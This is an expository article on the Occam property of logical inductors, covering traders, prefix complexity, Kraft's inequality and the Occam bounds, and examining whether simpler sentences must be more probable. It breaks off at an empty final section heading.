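# The Occam property of logical induction: what it guarantees about simplicity in predictions

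## What is a logical inductor, and how is the simplicity of a sentence measured?

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to logical and mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and for revising those probabilities as proofs arrive. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method and derived many properties from one condition, that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited gains against the probabilities at limited risk. One of these, the Occam property, is that in the long run the probability of any sentence that the axioms do not refute stays above a floor, and the floor is higher for sentences with shorter descriptions. The property is named after Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts equally well. The theorem draws on theories about betting and about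 the length of computer programs.

### Uncertainty about logical facts

A person can know exactly which program a computer runs and still not know what it will output. The input may depend on a coin toss that nobody saw, in which case the uncertainty is empirical and someone has to look at the coin to remove it. Or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and the person has not done the calculation. This uncertainty is logical, because the answer already follows from what the person knows, and they can work it out by thinking more, without any new observation.

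Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. If A implies B, its laws require B to be at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose it is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, since any statement implies a true one. A reasoner who obeys the laws must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. Only a reasoner who has already worked out every consequence of its beliefs can satisfy the laws in full. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this difficulty by 1950.

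The classical defence of those laws has the same problem. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a bookmaker can construct such a set of bets by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner does not. They propose a weaker requirement, that the reasoner avoid unlimited losses to bookmakers with limited computing power.

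### Prices, traders and plausible worlds

Logical induction starts with a theory Γ, a set of axioms in a formal language. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. A theorem prover works through the consequences of Γ. By day n it has produced a finite list D_n of proved sentences, and the list only grows. For instance, D_n might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

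Each day the reasoner gives every sentence φ a number P_n(φ) between 0 and 1. This number can be read as a probability, or as the price in dollars of a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. A trader is a betting strategy that specifies how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell each day, given that day's prices. It must be efficiently computable, which means that the time it takes to produce its strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n. The number of shares it trades must also vary continuously with the prices. To see why, suppose a sentence χ is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy χ at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every other price, no price would balance the market. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

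Many shares never pay out because the prover never settles the sentence. To value a trader's holdings, Garrabrant and colleagues use what can be called plausible worlds. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it respects the logical connectives (for example, "φ and ψ" is true exactly when both parts are) and makes every sentence in D_n true. Early on, many plausible worlds contradict Γ in ways the prover has not yet uncovered, and they drop out as the list grows. A sentence is independent if Γ neither proves nor refutes it, as Euclid's fifth postulate is independent of the first four. On every day, some plausible world makes an independent sentence true and another makes it false.

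For example, let φ and ψ be sentences such that Γ proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither sentence alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all, so its holdings are −5 + 10φ + 10ψ. These are worth −$5 in a plausible world where both sentences are false, and $5 in one where φ is true and ψ is false. Once the prover lists "φ or ψ", worlds where both sentences are false are no longer plausible, and the holdings are worth at least $5 in every world that remains. The trader has gained even though neither φ nor ψ will ever appear on the list. If the prices stay the same, it can repeat the purchase every day.

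The definition of exploitation generalises this bookkeeping. Let T_i stand for everything the trader acquires or gives up on day i, cash included, and let W(…) be the value of a set of holdings in the world W. The trader exploits the prices if the set of all values

W(T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n), for every day n and every world W that is plausible on day n,

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion then reads: a computable sequence of price assignments is a logical inductor over Γ if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

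An example shows how the definition rules out a persistent pricing mistake. Suppose that the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and that a trader buys one share a day. Until the prover lists the sentence, every share may be worthless in some plausible world, so the trader can be down by 50 cents for each day so far. After that day, each share is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, so the trader's gain grows by 50 cents a day without limit, while its possible loss remains finite.

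The lower bound in the definition has to hold in every plausible world, but the holdings count as unbounded above if, for any sum, they are worth more than that in some plausible world on some day. Large paper gains on an independent sentence therefore count in full, even though no proof will ever turn them into cash.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover. Roughly, for any one continuous trader, one can find prices at which it makes no trades. Their algorithm merges more and more traders into one combined trader as the days pass, and finds such prices for it each day. They call the result theoretically interesting but impractical, because the algorithm uses resources inefficiently and has poor guarantees about how soon its probabilities become good.

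### Where the prices settle

For every sentence φ, the prices of a logical inductor converge to a limiting probability P_∞(φ). The argument is a piece of trading. If the price did not settle, it would fall below some value p − ε infinitely often and also rise above p + ε infinitely often. A trader could buy one share at each low point and sell it at the next high point, and would earn at least 2ε each time while never holding more than one share. That is exploitation, so the price must settle. (The full proof replaces these abrupt trades with continuous ones.)

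The limits also obey the laws of probability, a property that Garrabrant and colleagues call limit coherence. Three conditions are enough for it, by a result of Haim Gaifman from 1964:

- if Γ proves φ, then P_∞(φ) = 1;
- if Γ refutes φ, then P_∞(φ) = 0;
- if Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P_∞(φ or ψ) = P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ).

If the limits violated any of these three conditions, some trader could make a steady profit. For example, if a provable φ had a limit of 0.9, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy shares worth $1 for about 90 cents every day. The three conditions imply that P_∞(not φ) = 1 − P_∞(φ), that provably equivalent sentences have the same limit, and that if φ provably implies ψ, then P_∞(φ) is no greater than P_∞(ψ). Together, the limits form a probability distribution over all worlds consistent with Γ.

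The probability for the digit of π must therefore converge to 0 or 1, since arithmetic decides the question. Coherence constrains an independent sentence much less. A distribution could give it a limit of exactly 0 and still satisfy all three conditions. The Occam property rules this out by setting a positive lower bound on the limit, which depends on the complexity of the sentence.

### Complexity as the length of a program

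The complexity of a sentence is defined relative to a fixed universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other computer when given suitable instructions. The prefix complexity κ(φ) of a sentence φ is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that makes this machine print φ and stop. The machine reads its input one bit at a time with no end marker, so the bits of a self-delimiting program must themselves determine where it ends. No complete program is therefore the beginning of another. Levin, Gács and Chaitin introduced the measure in 1974 and 1975, according to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010).

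A toy machine with five programs makes the definition concrete. Any input that begins with 111 keeps it running for ever.

| Program | Output | 2^(−length) |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | "0 = 0" | 1/4 |
| 01 | "0 = 1" | 1/4 |
| 100 | "1 + 1 = 2" | 1/8 |
| 101 | "0 = 0" | 1/8 |
| 110 | "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" | 1/8 |

Two programs output "0 = 0", and the shorter one is two bits long, so κ("0 = 0") = 2. The false sentence "0 = 1" also has complexity 2, and the other two sentences have complexity 3. κ measures the complexity of a sentence as a string of symbols, so it does not depend on whether the sentence is true or how long a proof of it would be.

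Each sentence φ gets the weight 2^(−κ(φ)), so every extra bit of complexity halves the weight. On the toy machine the weights are 1/4, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 3/4. By Kraft's inequality, the total never exceeds 1 on any self-delimiting machine. To see why, we can use a device from Gács (2021), *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, in which a coin toss supplies each bit that the machine reads. The tosses begin with 00 with probability 1/4, with 100 with probability 1/8, and with any given program with probability 2^(−length). No series of tosses can begin with two different programs, because no program is the beginning of another. The events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. On the toy machine the sum over all programs is 7/8, and the missing 1/8 is the probability that the tosses begin with 111. The weights count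 only the shortest program for each sentence, which can only lower the sum. The proof also works for infinitely many programs, and *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) gives it in terms of sets of infinite bit strings.

The argument would fail without the self-delimiting rule. There are 2^n bit strings of length n, so if all of them could serve as programs, each length would contribute a total weight of 1, and the sum would be infinite. With the rule, the weights behave almost like probabilities, but *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* notes that they do not sum to 1.

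Kraft's inequality also implies that simple sentences are rare. Each sentence of complexity k or less contributes at least 2^(−k) to a sum that is at most 1, so there can be at most 2^k such sentences. A long string is simple if it is regular. For example, a program of about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, plus a constant, can print n zeros (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*). A million zeros therefore need about 29 bits plus the constant, while a million coin tosses will almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. The constant depends on the choice of universal machine, and changing the machine shifts all complexities by at most a fixed number of bits.

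### Approximation from below and maximality

No algorithm can compute κ(φ) for every sentence φ, but one can run all possible programs in parallel, a few more steps each round, and record the shortest that has produced φ so far. Suppose that on the toy machine the program 101 outputs "0 = 0" after ten steps and the program 00 does so only after a million. The estimated weight of "0 = 0" stays at 1/8 for a long time, then rises to 1/4 when 00 finishes. At step one thousand the estimate is still 1/8, and there is no general method for telling whether a shorter program will later produce the sentence.

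A quantity that behaves like this is approximable from below. In Grünwald and Vitányi's definition, a function f is approximable from below if a program outputs, for each x and each stage t, a rational number that never decreases as t grows and that converges to f(x). We can't tell from these outputs how close the current estimate is to f(x). If a second program supplied estimates that converged from above, the gap between the two would bound the error, and f would be computable. On any given day, estimates from below may understate a sentence's weight but never overstate it, so a trader that uses them as spending limits never spends more than the true weights allow.

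Among all weightings of this kind, 2^(−κ) is the largest, up to a constant factor. Let f be any assignment of non-negative weights to sentences that is approximable from below and whose weights sum to at most 1. Then there is a positive constant c such that

2^(−κ(φ)) ≥ c · f(φ) for every sentence φ.

The constant depends on f but not on φ. Grünwald and Vitányi put it at about 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program for f, so weightings that are easier to describe have larger constants.

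The proof turns large weights into short programs, and Gács carries it out with segments of the line from 0 to 1. Run the estimates of f. For each power 2^(−k) that the estimate for φ exceeds, reserve for φ a fresh segment of length 2^(−k−1). The segments for φ together take up no more than f(φ), so there is room for those of all sentences. Inside each segment, find a largest interval that consists of all numbers whose binary digits begin with some fixed string, and let that string be a program for φ. Because the segments do not overlap, no program is the beginning of another. The longest segment for φ has at least a quarter of the length f(φ), and the interval inside it at least a quarter of that again. The program therefore has at most log₂(1/f(φ)) + 4 bits. The universal machine can imitate the machine that reads these programs at the price of some fixed number d of extra bits, which gives

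κ(φ) ≤ log₂(1/f(φ)) + 4 + d,

and this is the inequality above with c = 2^(−4−d).

Suppose we list all sentences by some mechanical rule and give the i-th sentence the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). Because these weights sum to 1 and are easy to compute, the weight 2^(−κ) of the i-th sentence is at least a fixed fraction of 1/(i(i + 1)). It can also be much greater. For example, the sentence at place 2^1000 gets a weight of about 2^(−2000) from the list, but a short program can compute the number 2^1000 and look up the sentence, so its complexity is a few dozen bits plus a constant.

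The weight 2^(−κ) counts only the shortest program for a sentence, even when other programs also produce it. On the toy machine, two programs produce "0 = 0", so random tosses yield it with probability 3/8, while its weight is only 1/4. The coding theorem, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) restates, says that the two ways of counting never differ by more than a constant factor that depends only on the machine. Gács remarks that this was not obvious in advance. A sentence might have had a high probability only because many long programs produce it, but the theorem implies that any such sentence also has a short program.

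### Occamian priors

In Bayesian reasoning, a prior is the probability assignment one has before seeing any evidence. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of hypotheses that predicted the evidence well and lowers that of the others. An Occamian prior gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and the standard way to formalize this is to apply the weighting 2^(−κ) to descriptions of hypotheses. Grünwald and Vitányi call this weighting "a rigorous form of Occam's razor". If two hypotheses predict every observation equally well, the ratio of their probabilities stays as the prior set it. If one takes ten bits more to describe, the simpler one therefore remains 2^10, or about a thousand, times as probable, however much evidence comes in.

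## What exactly does the Occam property guarantee, and when?

The Occam property is a theorem about limiting probabilities, and it has two halves. For every logical inductor over Γ there is a positive constant C such that, for every sentence φ,

- if Γ does not refute φ, then P_∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ));
- if Γ does not prove φ, then P_∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)).

These are the Occam bounds. The first is a lower bound on P_∞(φ), and the second is an upper bound. The upper bound is equivalent to a lower bound on the probability of not φ, because P_∞(not φ) = 1 − P_∞(φ).

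### One constant for all sentences

The theorem uses a single constant C for every sentence it covers. If C could depend on the sentence, the theorem would be nearly trivial, because any sentence with a positive limit would satisfy the lower bound C · 2^(−κ(φ)) with C = P_∞(φ) · 2^(κ(φ)), whatever κ measured. Since infinitely many sentences share the same C, their limits cannot fall much faster than 2^(−κ). For example, no logical inductor can give every independent sentence a limit of 2^(−2κ(φ)). Those limits are all positive, but they drop below the bound once κ(φ) exceeds log₂(1/C).

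C depends on the logical inductor and on the universal machine that defines κ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the bounds by showing that some trader would exploit the prices if no constant worked. This establishes that C exists but doesn't give its value. If we write C as 2^(−c), the floor is 2^(−(κ(φ)+c)), as if every sentence were an unknown c bits more complex than it is.

Suppose, for illustration, that C is 0.01, and take an independent sentence φ with κ(φ) = 20. The lower bound on its limiting probability is 0.01 × 2^-20, or about 9.5 in a billion, so the limit must lie between about 0.0000000095 and 0.9999999905. Ten more bits of complexity would make the lower bound 1,024 times smaller, or about 9.3 in a trillion. The bounds exclude only extreme values, so the 20-bit sentence could have a limit of 0.001, 0.5 or 0.999.

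No algorithm computes κ(φ) for every φ, but an upper bound on it is enough to give a lower bound on the limiting probability. If a self-delimiting program of ℓ bits prints φ, then κ(φ) is at most ℓ, so the limiting probability of an unrefuted φ is at least C · 2^(−ℓ). Finding a shorter program raises this lower bound.

### Non-dogmatism and Cromwell's rule

The Occam bounds imply a weaker theorem, called non-dogmatism, that omits the rate 2^(−κ): P_∞(φ) is greater than 0 if Γ does not refute φ, and less than 1 if Γ does not prove φ. This follows because a program can print any sentence φ by containing it in full, so κ(φ) is finite and C · 2^(−κ(φ)) is greater than 0.

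Non-dogmatism also has a short proof of its own. Suppose that Γ does not refute φ and that the price of φ nevertheless converges to 0. A trader buys one share when the price is below 50 cents, another when it is below 25 cents, another when it is below 12.5 cents, and so on. It spends less than a dollar in total and acquires more and more shares. On every day some plausible world makes φ true, and in that world each share is worth $1. The trader's holdings therefore have no upper limit while its loss can't exceed a dollar, which is exploitation. (As with convergence, the full proof replaces the abrupt purchases with continuous ones.)

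The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name "Cromwell's rule" to a similar requirement in ordinary probability theory, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken. The rule is that only statements that are logically true or false should have a probability of 1 or 0. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a prior of 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence. Lindley advised giving even the claim that the moon is made of green cheese a small probability, such as one in a million, since otherwise an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change one's mind.

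The Occam bounds also give an estimate of how much evidence is enough to outweigh a low starting probability. This estimate follows easily from the theorem but is not part of its published statement. If the 20-bit sentence's probability is exactly at its floor, the odds in its favour are about 1 to 105 million. Those odds double with each observation that is twice as probable if the sentence is true as if it is false, given the earlier observations. After 27 such observations, the sentence is more likely true than false. In general, κ(φ) + log₂(1/C) doublings are enough to reach even odds.

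Garrabrant and colleagues describe non-dogmatism as an inductive property for a related reason. The probability of A given B is the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of B, which is undefined if B has probability 0. A non-dogmatic reasoner can take a sentence that nobody has proved or disproved, suppose it is true, and obtain coherent probabilities for everything else.

### Which sentences the bounds constrain

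Limit coherence already settles the limit of any sentence that Γ proves or refutes, so the bounds add information only about independent sentences.

| Status of φ | Limit P_∞(φ) | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ proves φ | 1 | adds nothing | does not apply |
| Γ refutes φ | 0 | does not apply | adds nothing |
| φ is independent | strictly between 0 and 1 | applies | applies |

Complexity therefore has no effect on the limiting probability of a sentence that the axioms decide. For example, the very short sentence "0 = 1" has a limiting probability of 0, while a theorem whose statement fills a thousand pages has a limiting probability of 1.

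The floor applies to a sentence only if Γ does not refute it, and establishing this can be as hard as establishing whether the sentence is true. For example, let Γ be Peano arithmetic and consider Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and Γ can refute the conjecture by checking finitely many sums. If the conjecture is true, Γ does not refute it, assuming Γ proves no falsehoods. The floor therefore applies to the conjecture if and only if the conjecture is true, so one cannot cite the Occam property as a reason to give it a positive probability in the limit without first assuming that it is true.

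Other sentences are known to be independent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. If it proves no falsehoods, it cannot refute its consistency either. The probability that any logical inductor over Peano arithmetic assigns to "Peano arithmetic is consistent" therefore converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1.

Adding constants c_1, c_2, c_3 and so on to the language, with no axiom that mentions them, gives many more independent sentences. Γ neither proves nor refutes a claim such as "c_1 = 10 and c_2 = 7 and c_3 = −3", and the claim's complexity sets its floor. By the earlier estimate for strings of zeros, the claim that the first thousand constants are all 0 has a complexity of about 17 bits plus a constant. A claim that assigns them a thousand zeros and ones from coin tosses will almost certainly have a complexity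 of about a thousand bits, so its floor is lower by a factor of roughly 2^983, up to a constant.

### Limits and single days

Both bounds concern the limit P_∞(φ), not the price P_n(φ) on any particular day n. The logical induction criterion alone can't restrict the price on a particular day, because it rules out only unlimited gains by traders, and mistakes on a finite number of days let a trader gain only a finite amount.

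The theorem of closure under finite perturbations makes this precise. If two computable sequences of prices differ on only finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, one can take a logical inductor, set the price of every sentence to 0 on day 23, or even on each of the first trillion days, and still have a logical inductor.

The proof converts a trader that exploits one sequence into a trader that exploits the other. Suppose a trader exploits the original prices. The new trader follows the same strategy, but wherever the strategy uses a price from an altered day, the new trader substitutes the original price, which is written into its program as a constant. It therefore buys and sells the same shares as before. Only the cost of its trades on the altered days is different, and this changes the value of its holdings by a fixed amount from then on.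 Its gains are therefore still unlimited and its losses still limited, so it exploits the altered prices.

Cromwell's rule has a natural extension to logical uncertainty, namely that a reasoner should not give probability 0 or 1 to a sentence that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Logical inductors can break this extended rule on any given day. A price of 1 for the claim that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four would be an error of this kind. But altering finitely many days has no effect on the limits, so the Occam bounds still hold, with the same C. For each unrefuted sentence there is some day after which the price always stays above half the floor. (It need not stay above the floor itself, because it could converge to that value from below.)

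One might hope to calculate how long to wait, but there is no general method for doing so. Suppose that Γ can represent computable functions, as Peano arithmetic can, and that a computable function f(φ, ε) named a day after which every provable sentence φ has a price above 1 − ε. One could then decide whether Γ proves any given φ by running two searches at once:

1. Search for a proof of φ.
2. Search for a whole number b and a day n later than f(φ, 1/b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b.

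If φ is provable, the first search succeeds, and the second never does because of what f guarantees. If φ is not provable, non-dogmatism implies that the limit of its price is below 1. Then for some b the price stays below 1 − 1/b from some day on, so the second search succeeds. One of the searches therefore always ends and correctly settles whether φ is provable. But no algorithm can decide provability in such a theory, so f cannot be computable.

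Therefore, no computable function can compute, for every sentence and every ε, a day after which the price stays within ε of its limit. If the price of a conjecture has been at 0.97 for a million days, the conjecture may be a theorem that has not yet been proved, or it may be independent with a limit near 0.97. In general, there is no way to tell how many more days it would take to find out which.

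### Timely guarantees

Other theorems about logical inductors do concern prices on finite days. They apply to sequences of sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … that a program can generate efficiently, by the same standard used for traders. Provability induction, the simplest of these theorems, states that if Γ proves every sentence in such a sequence, then P_n(φ_n) converges to 1. For large n, the inductor gives the nth sentence a high price on day n, even if the prover needs far longer to prove it.

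For example, suppose that a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but Γ cannot prove this in general. For each n, let φ_n be the sentence "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". These sentences are easy to write down, and running the program to the end gives a proof of each one in Γ. If the run for input n takes 2^n days, the price of φ_n on day n will still be close to 1 once n is large enough. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these sentences cheaply and wait for the proofs.

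A similar theorem covers statistical patterns. One example is a sequence of claims that certain very remote digits of π are 7. If no efficient strategy can pick out a subset of these claims that is true more or less often than one time in ten, the price of the nth claim on day n converges to 10%. Each claim's price later moves to 0% or 100%, when the prover reaches its digit.

The complexity of the individual sentences does not appear in either theorem. Provability induction depends on whether the sentences are provable and on how quickly a program can list them. The Occam bounds add no information about these sentences, since their limits are already 1. The Occam bounds also hold one sentence fixed as the number of days goes to infinity, while in provability induction the sentence changes with the day.

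Provability induction guarantees that P_n(φ_n) is within ε of 1 for all n beyond some N, but gives no value for N, so "timely" does not imply a deadline. N can be arbitrarily large because logical inductors are closed under finite perturbations.

### Why the floor does not carry over to finite days

One timely theorem, called Affine Coherence, connects limits to prices on finite days, so it might give a day-by-day version of the Occam floor. Suppose φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … is an efficiently generated sequence of sentences whose limits P_∞(φ_n) are all at least some fixed number a. Applied to single sentences, the theorem implies that for every number b below a, the price P_n(φ_n) is above b for all large enough n. For example, if all the limits were at least 0.2, the price of the nth sentence on day n would eventually stay above 0.19.

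The next two arguments go beyond the published proofs. The first shows that the Occam bounds do not supply a suitable a. Suppose the φ_n are an efficiently generated sequence of distinct sentences, none of which Γ refutes. By Kraft's inequality, at most 2^k sentences have complexity k or less. Because the φ_n are distinct, κ(φ_n) must grow without limit, so the floor C · 2^(−κ(φ_n)) shrinks to 0. With C = 0.01, for example, at most about a million sentences in the whole language have a floor of 9.5 in a billion or higher. The Occam bounds therefore guarantee only a = 0 for the entire sequence, which is trivial because prices are never negative.

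Multiplying φ_n by 2^(κ(φ_n)) to cancel the shrinkage of the lower bound doesn't help. Affine Coherence covers weighted sums of sentences, but it requires the total size of the weights to stay below a fixed number, and these weights grow without limit. Repeating one sentence forever keeps the lower bound constant, but the theorem then gives only what convergence already implies. Some sequences of distinct sentences do have limiting probabilities above a fixed positive number, for example when a program can list the sentences and they are jointly consistent with Γ, but a separate theorem proves this.

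The second derivation gets a weaker floor on finite days directly from the criterion. It uses a trader that on day n buys n shares of φ_n if the price is at most 1/(2n³), none if the price is 1/n³ or more, and a proportionate number in between. The trader spends at most n · 1/n³ = 1/n² dollars on day n, so it spends less than $1.65 in total. If the price of φ_n on day n is at most 1/(2n³) for infinitely many n, then on each of those days the trader buys n shares of a sentence that is true in some plausible world, where its holdings are worth at least n − 1.65 dollars. These values have no upper limit, so the trader exploits the prices. In a logical inductor, P_n(φ_n) must therefore exceed 1/(2n³) on all but finitely many days.

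This floor depends on a sentence's position in the sequence and not directly on its complexity, although the two are related. A program that contains the sequence's generator and the number n can print φ_n, so κ(φ_n) is at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n plus a constant. The Occam floor on the limiting probability of φ_n is therefore at least a constant multiple of 1/(n · (log₂ n)²), which is much higher than 1/(2n³) for large n.

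## Are simpler sentences always more probable?

Simpler sentences are not always more probable. The Occam bounds guarantee a simple sentence a higher minimum limiting probability than a complex one, but a sentence whose guaranteed minimum is very low can still have a limiting probability close to 1. Requiring that no sentence be more probable than a simpler one would be a much stronger condition. The arguments below rely on standard facts about probability and complexity, and most of them go beyond the published proofs about logical inductors.

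### A sentence and its negation

A program can print "not φ" by printing "not" and then running the shortest program for φ. A similar program turns "not φ" back into φ, so the complexities of the two sentences differ by at most a fixed number of bits. Manfred (2014), in *Thought experiments on simplicity in logical probability*, points out that complex sentences therefore can't all be improbable, because if φ is complex then so is its negation, and the two probabilities must add up to 1.

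This observation leads to a proof that no coherent assignment ranks sentences by simplicity, even roughly. Suppose no sentence were more probable than any sentence at least a million bits simpler. Take any sentence φ, and choose ψ so complex that ψ and "not ψ" are both at least a million bits more complex than φ and "not φ". Either ψ or "not ψ" has a probability of at least 1/2, so φ and "not φ" must both have a probability of at least 1/2. Because these two probabilities sum to 1, each is exactly 1/2. This is a contradiction when φ is "1 + 1 = 2", whose limiting probability is 1.

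The ranking still fails when restricted to independent sentences. Suppose the language also includes symbols b_1, b_2, b_3 and so on, where b_i means "the ith bit is 1" and no axiom in Γ mentions any of them. The same argument would give every independent sentence a probability of 1/2. But the four possible combinations of the first two bits correspond to four independent sentences whose probabilities sum to 1, so they cannot all have probability 1/2.

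The Occam bounds treat φ and "not φ" alike. They keep the probability of a simple sentence further from both 0 and 1 than that of a complex one. Scott Garrabrant, who later proved the bounds with his co-authors, described earlier proposals in similar terms in a comment on Manfred's post. He knew of no proposed prior that made simple sentences more likely to be true. Paul Christiano's proposal favoured neutrality more strongly for simple sentences than for complex ones. Garrabrant thought that such priors seem to favour simple sentences only because people usually look at lists in which exactly one sentence is true. If the list has three sentences, their average probability is 1/3, so moving a simple one towards 1/2 generally raises its probability. If exactly five out of seven sentences were true, the average would be 5/7, and moving the simple ones towards 1/2 would generally lower their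 probability.

### A thousand unknown bits

There are 2^1000 claims of the form "the first 1,000 bits are x", where x is a string of 1,000 zeros and ones. Exactly one of them is true in any world, so their limiting probabilities sum to 1. If 1% or more of them had probabilities above 100 · 2^(−1000), those alone would add up to more than 1. So for over 99% of strings, "the first 1,000 bits are x" has a probability of at most 100 · 2^(−1000), and "the first 1,000 bits are not x" has a probability of at least 1 − 100 · 2^(−1000), which is within about 10^(−299) of certainty.

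Most of these nearly certain sentences are very complex. By Kraft's inequality, at most 2^990 strings have a complexity of 990 bits or less, which is less than one in a thousand of the 2^1000 possible values of x. Any program that prints "the first 1,000 bits are not x" can be made to print x alone by adding a fixed number of bits, so the sentence is at least as complex as x, up to a constant.

The claims "the first 1,000 bits are all 0" and "the first 1,000 bits are all 1" have complexities of only about 17 bits plus a constant. They cannot both be true, so at most one can have a probability above one half.

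| Sentence | Complexity in bits, up to a constant | Limiting probability |
|---|---|---|
| The first 1,000 bits are all 0 | about 17 | at most 1/2 for this sentence or the next |
| The first 1,000 bits are all 1 | about 17 | at most 1/2 for this sentence or the previous one |
| The first 1,000 bits are x (for most x) | about 1,000 | at most 100 · 2^(−1000) |
| The first 1,000 bits are not x (for most x) | about 1,000 | at least 1 − 100 · 2^(−1000) |

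At least one of the simple sentences is therefore less probable than an enormous number of complex ones. This holds for every logical inductor, whatever its constant C. If the constants in the complexities are large, a longer string gives the same result.

The last two rows also show how much the floor's accuracy can vary. A self-delimiting program can print any 1,000-bit string x in about 1,021 bits plus a constant d, so the claim that the bits are x has a floor of at least C · 2^(−1021−d). For most x, the actual limit is at most 100 · 2^(−1000), or about 210 million · 2^d/C times this floor, which is a small gap for numbers of this size. The claim's denial has a similar floor but a limit close to 1, so its floor is about 300 orders of magnitude too low.

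### A better floor for weak claims

The denial has such an uninformative floor because κ measures how long a description a sentence needs, not how much the sentence claims. In a comment on Manfred's post, cousin_it gives the example that "A and B and C and D" is about as complex as "A or B or C or D" but is true in far fewer cases. A long conjunction should usually be improbable and a long disjunction probable.

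Coherence makes up for part of this. If Γ proves that ψ implies φ, then φ is at least as probable as ψ in the limit, so φ inherits the floor of ψ:

P_∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(ψ)) for every ψ that Γ does not refute and that provably implies φ.

The best floor for φ therefore depends on the simplest unrefuted sentence that implies it, which can be much simpler than φ itself. For example, if x begins with a 1, "the first bit is 0" implies that the first 1,000 bits are not x. If x begins with a 0, "the first bit is 1" implies the same thing. So the denial of each of the 2^1000 strings follows from one of two short sentences. If neither sentence takes more than 30 bits, every denial has a limiting probability of at least C · 2^(−30), whereas the floor from its own complexity is typically around C · 2^(−1000).

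The condition that Γ does not refute ψ is essential. The sentence "0 = 1" is short and implies every sentence, so without the condition even refutable sentences would have a positive lower bound on their probability.

One can get a higher floor for φ by adding the floors of several mutually exclusive sentences that each imply it. By Kraft's inequality, the total is at most C, so if C is 0.01, this method never gives a floor above 1%. The near-certainty that the first 1,000 bits are not x comes from counting strings, and the Occam bounds alone could not establish it.

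A very specific claim gains almost nothing from sentences that imply it, because they can't be much simpler than the claim itself. Suppose that Γ does not refute ψ and that ψ implies "the first 1,000 bits are x". A program that contains the shortest program for ψ and the number 1,000 can list the consequences of Γ and ψ together until it finds one of the form "the first 1,000 bits are y". Since ψ is consistent with Γ, y must be x. The complexity of x is therefore at most κ(ψ) plus about 17 bits and a constant. If x takes 1,000 bits to describe, ψ takes at least 1,000 bits minus this small margin.

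A matching upper bound holds. A sentence φ is at most as probable as any sentence χ that it implies, so if Γ does not prove χ, then P_∞(φ) is at most 1 − C · 2^(−κ(χ)). This bound is weak because it is never below 1 − C.

### Infinitely many rival hypotheses

Occam's razor usually concerns rival hypotheses, at most one of which can be true. A list of such rivals doesn't include the negation of each hypothesis, so the complex hypotheses can all be improbable. If the list is infinite, the probabilities must decline at some point.

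Let H_i be the hypothesis that the first 1 among the bits is at place i. For example, H_2 says that the first bit is 0 and the second is 1. No two of these hypotheses can be true together, so the probabilities of any number of them sum to at most 1. At most 100 can therefore have a probability of 1% or more, and in general at most 1/ε can have a probability of at least ε. This means that the probabilities tend to 0 along the list, and that for any given ε, every hypothesis above some level of complexity has a probability below ε.

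This argument does very little to establish Occam's razor. It works for every numbering of the hypotheses, and for every measure of complexity that assigns only finitely many hypotheses to each level. It also puts no limit on how late the decline begins. For example, one could pick a number with a thousand random digits, give the hypothesis with that number a probability of 90%, and divide the remaining 10% among the others so that the first trillion share only 10^(−20). The probabilities still tend to 0, but a reasoner with this prior strongly prefers one very complex hypothesis to all the simple ones. The argument also allows a prior that gives probability 0 to every hypothesis but one.

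In the discussion of Manfred's post, Richard Kennaway argues more precisely that complex hypotheses must on average be at least exponentially less likely, because there are exponentially many of them. For example, the 2^1000 possible claims about what the first 1,000 bits are have an average probability of exactly 2^(−1000). But individual hypotheses can be exceptions to the average, and the argument applies only when there are that many hypotheses to consider. Manfred replies with the example of a complicated sum that a trusted source says equals A, B or C, three expressions of different complexity. These three hypotheses can have any probabilities that add up to 1, including equal ones.

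### A ceiling for computable priors

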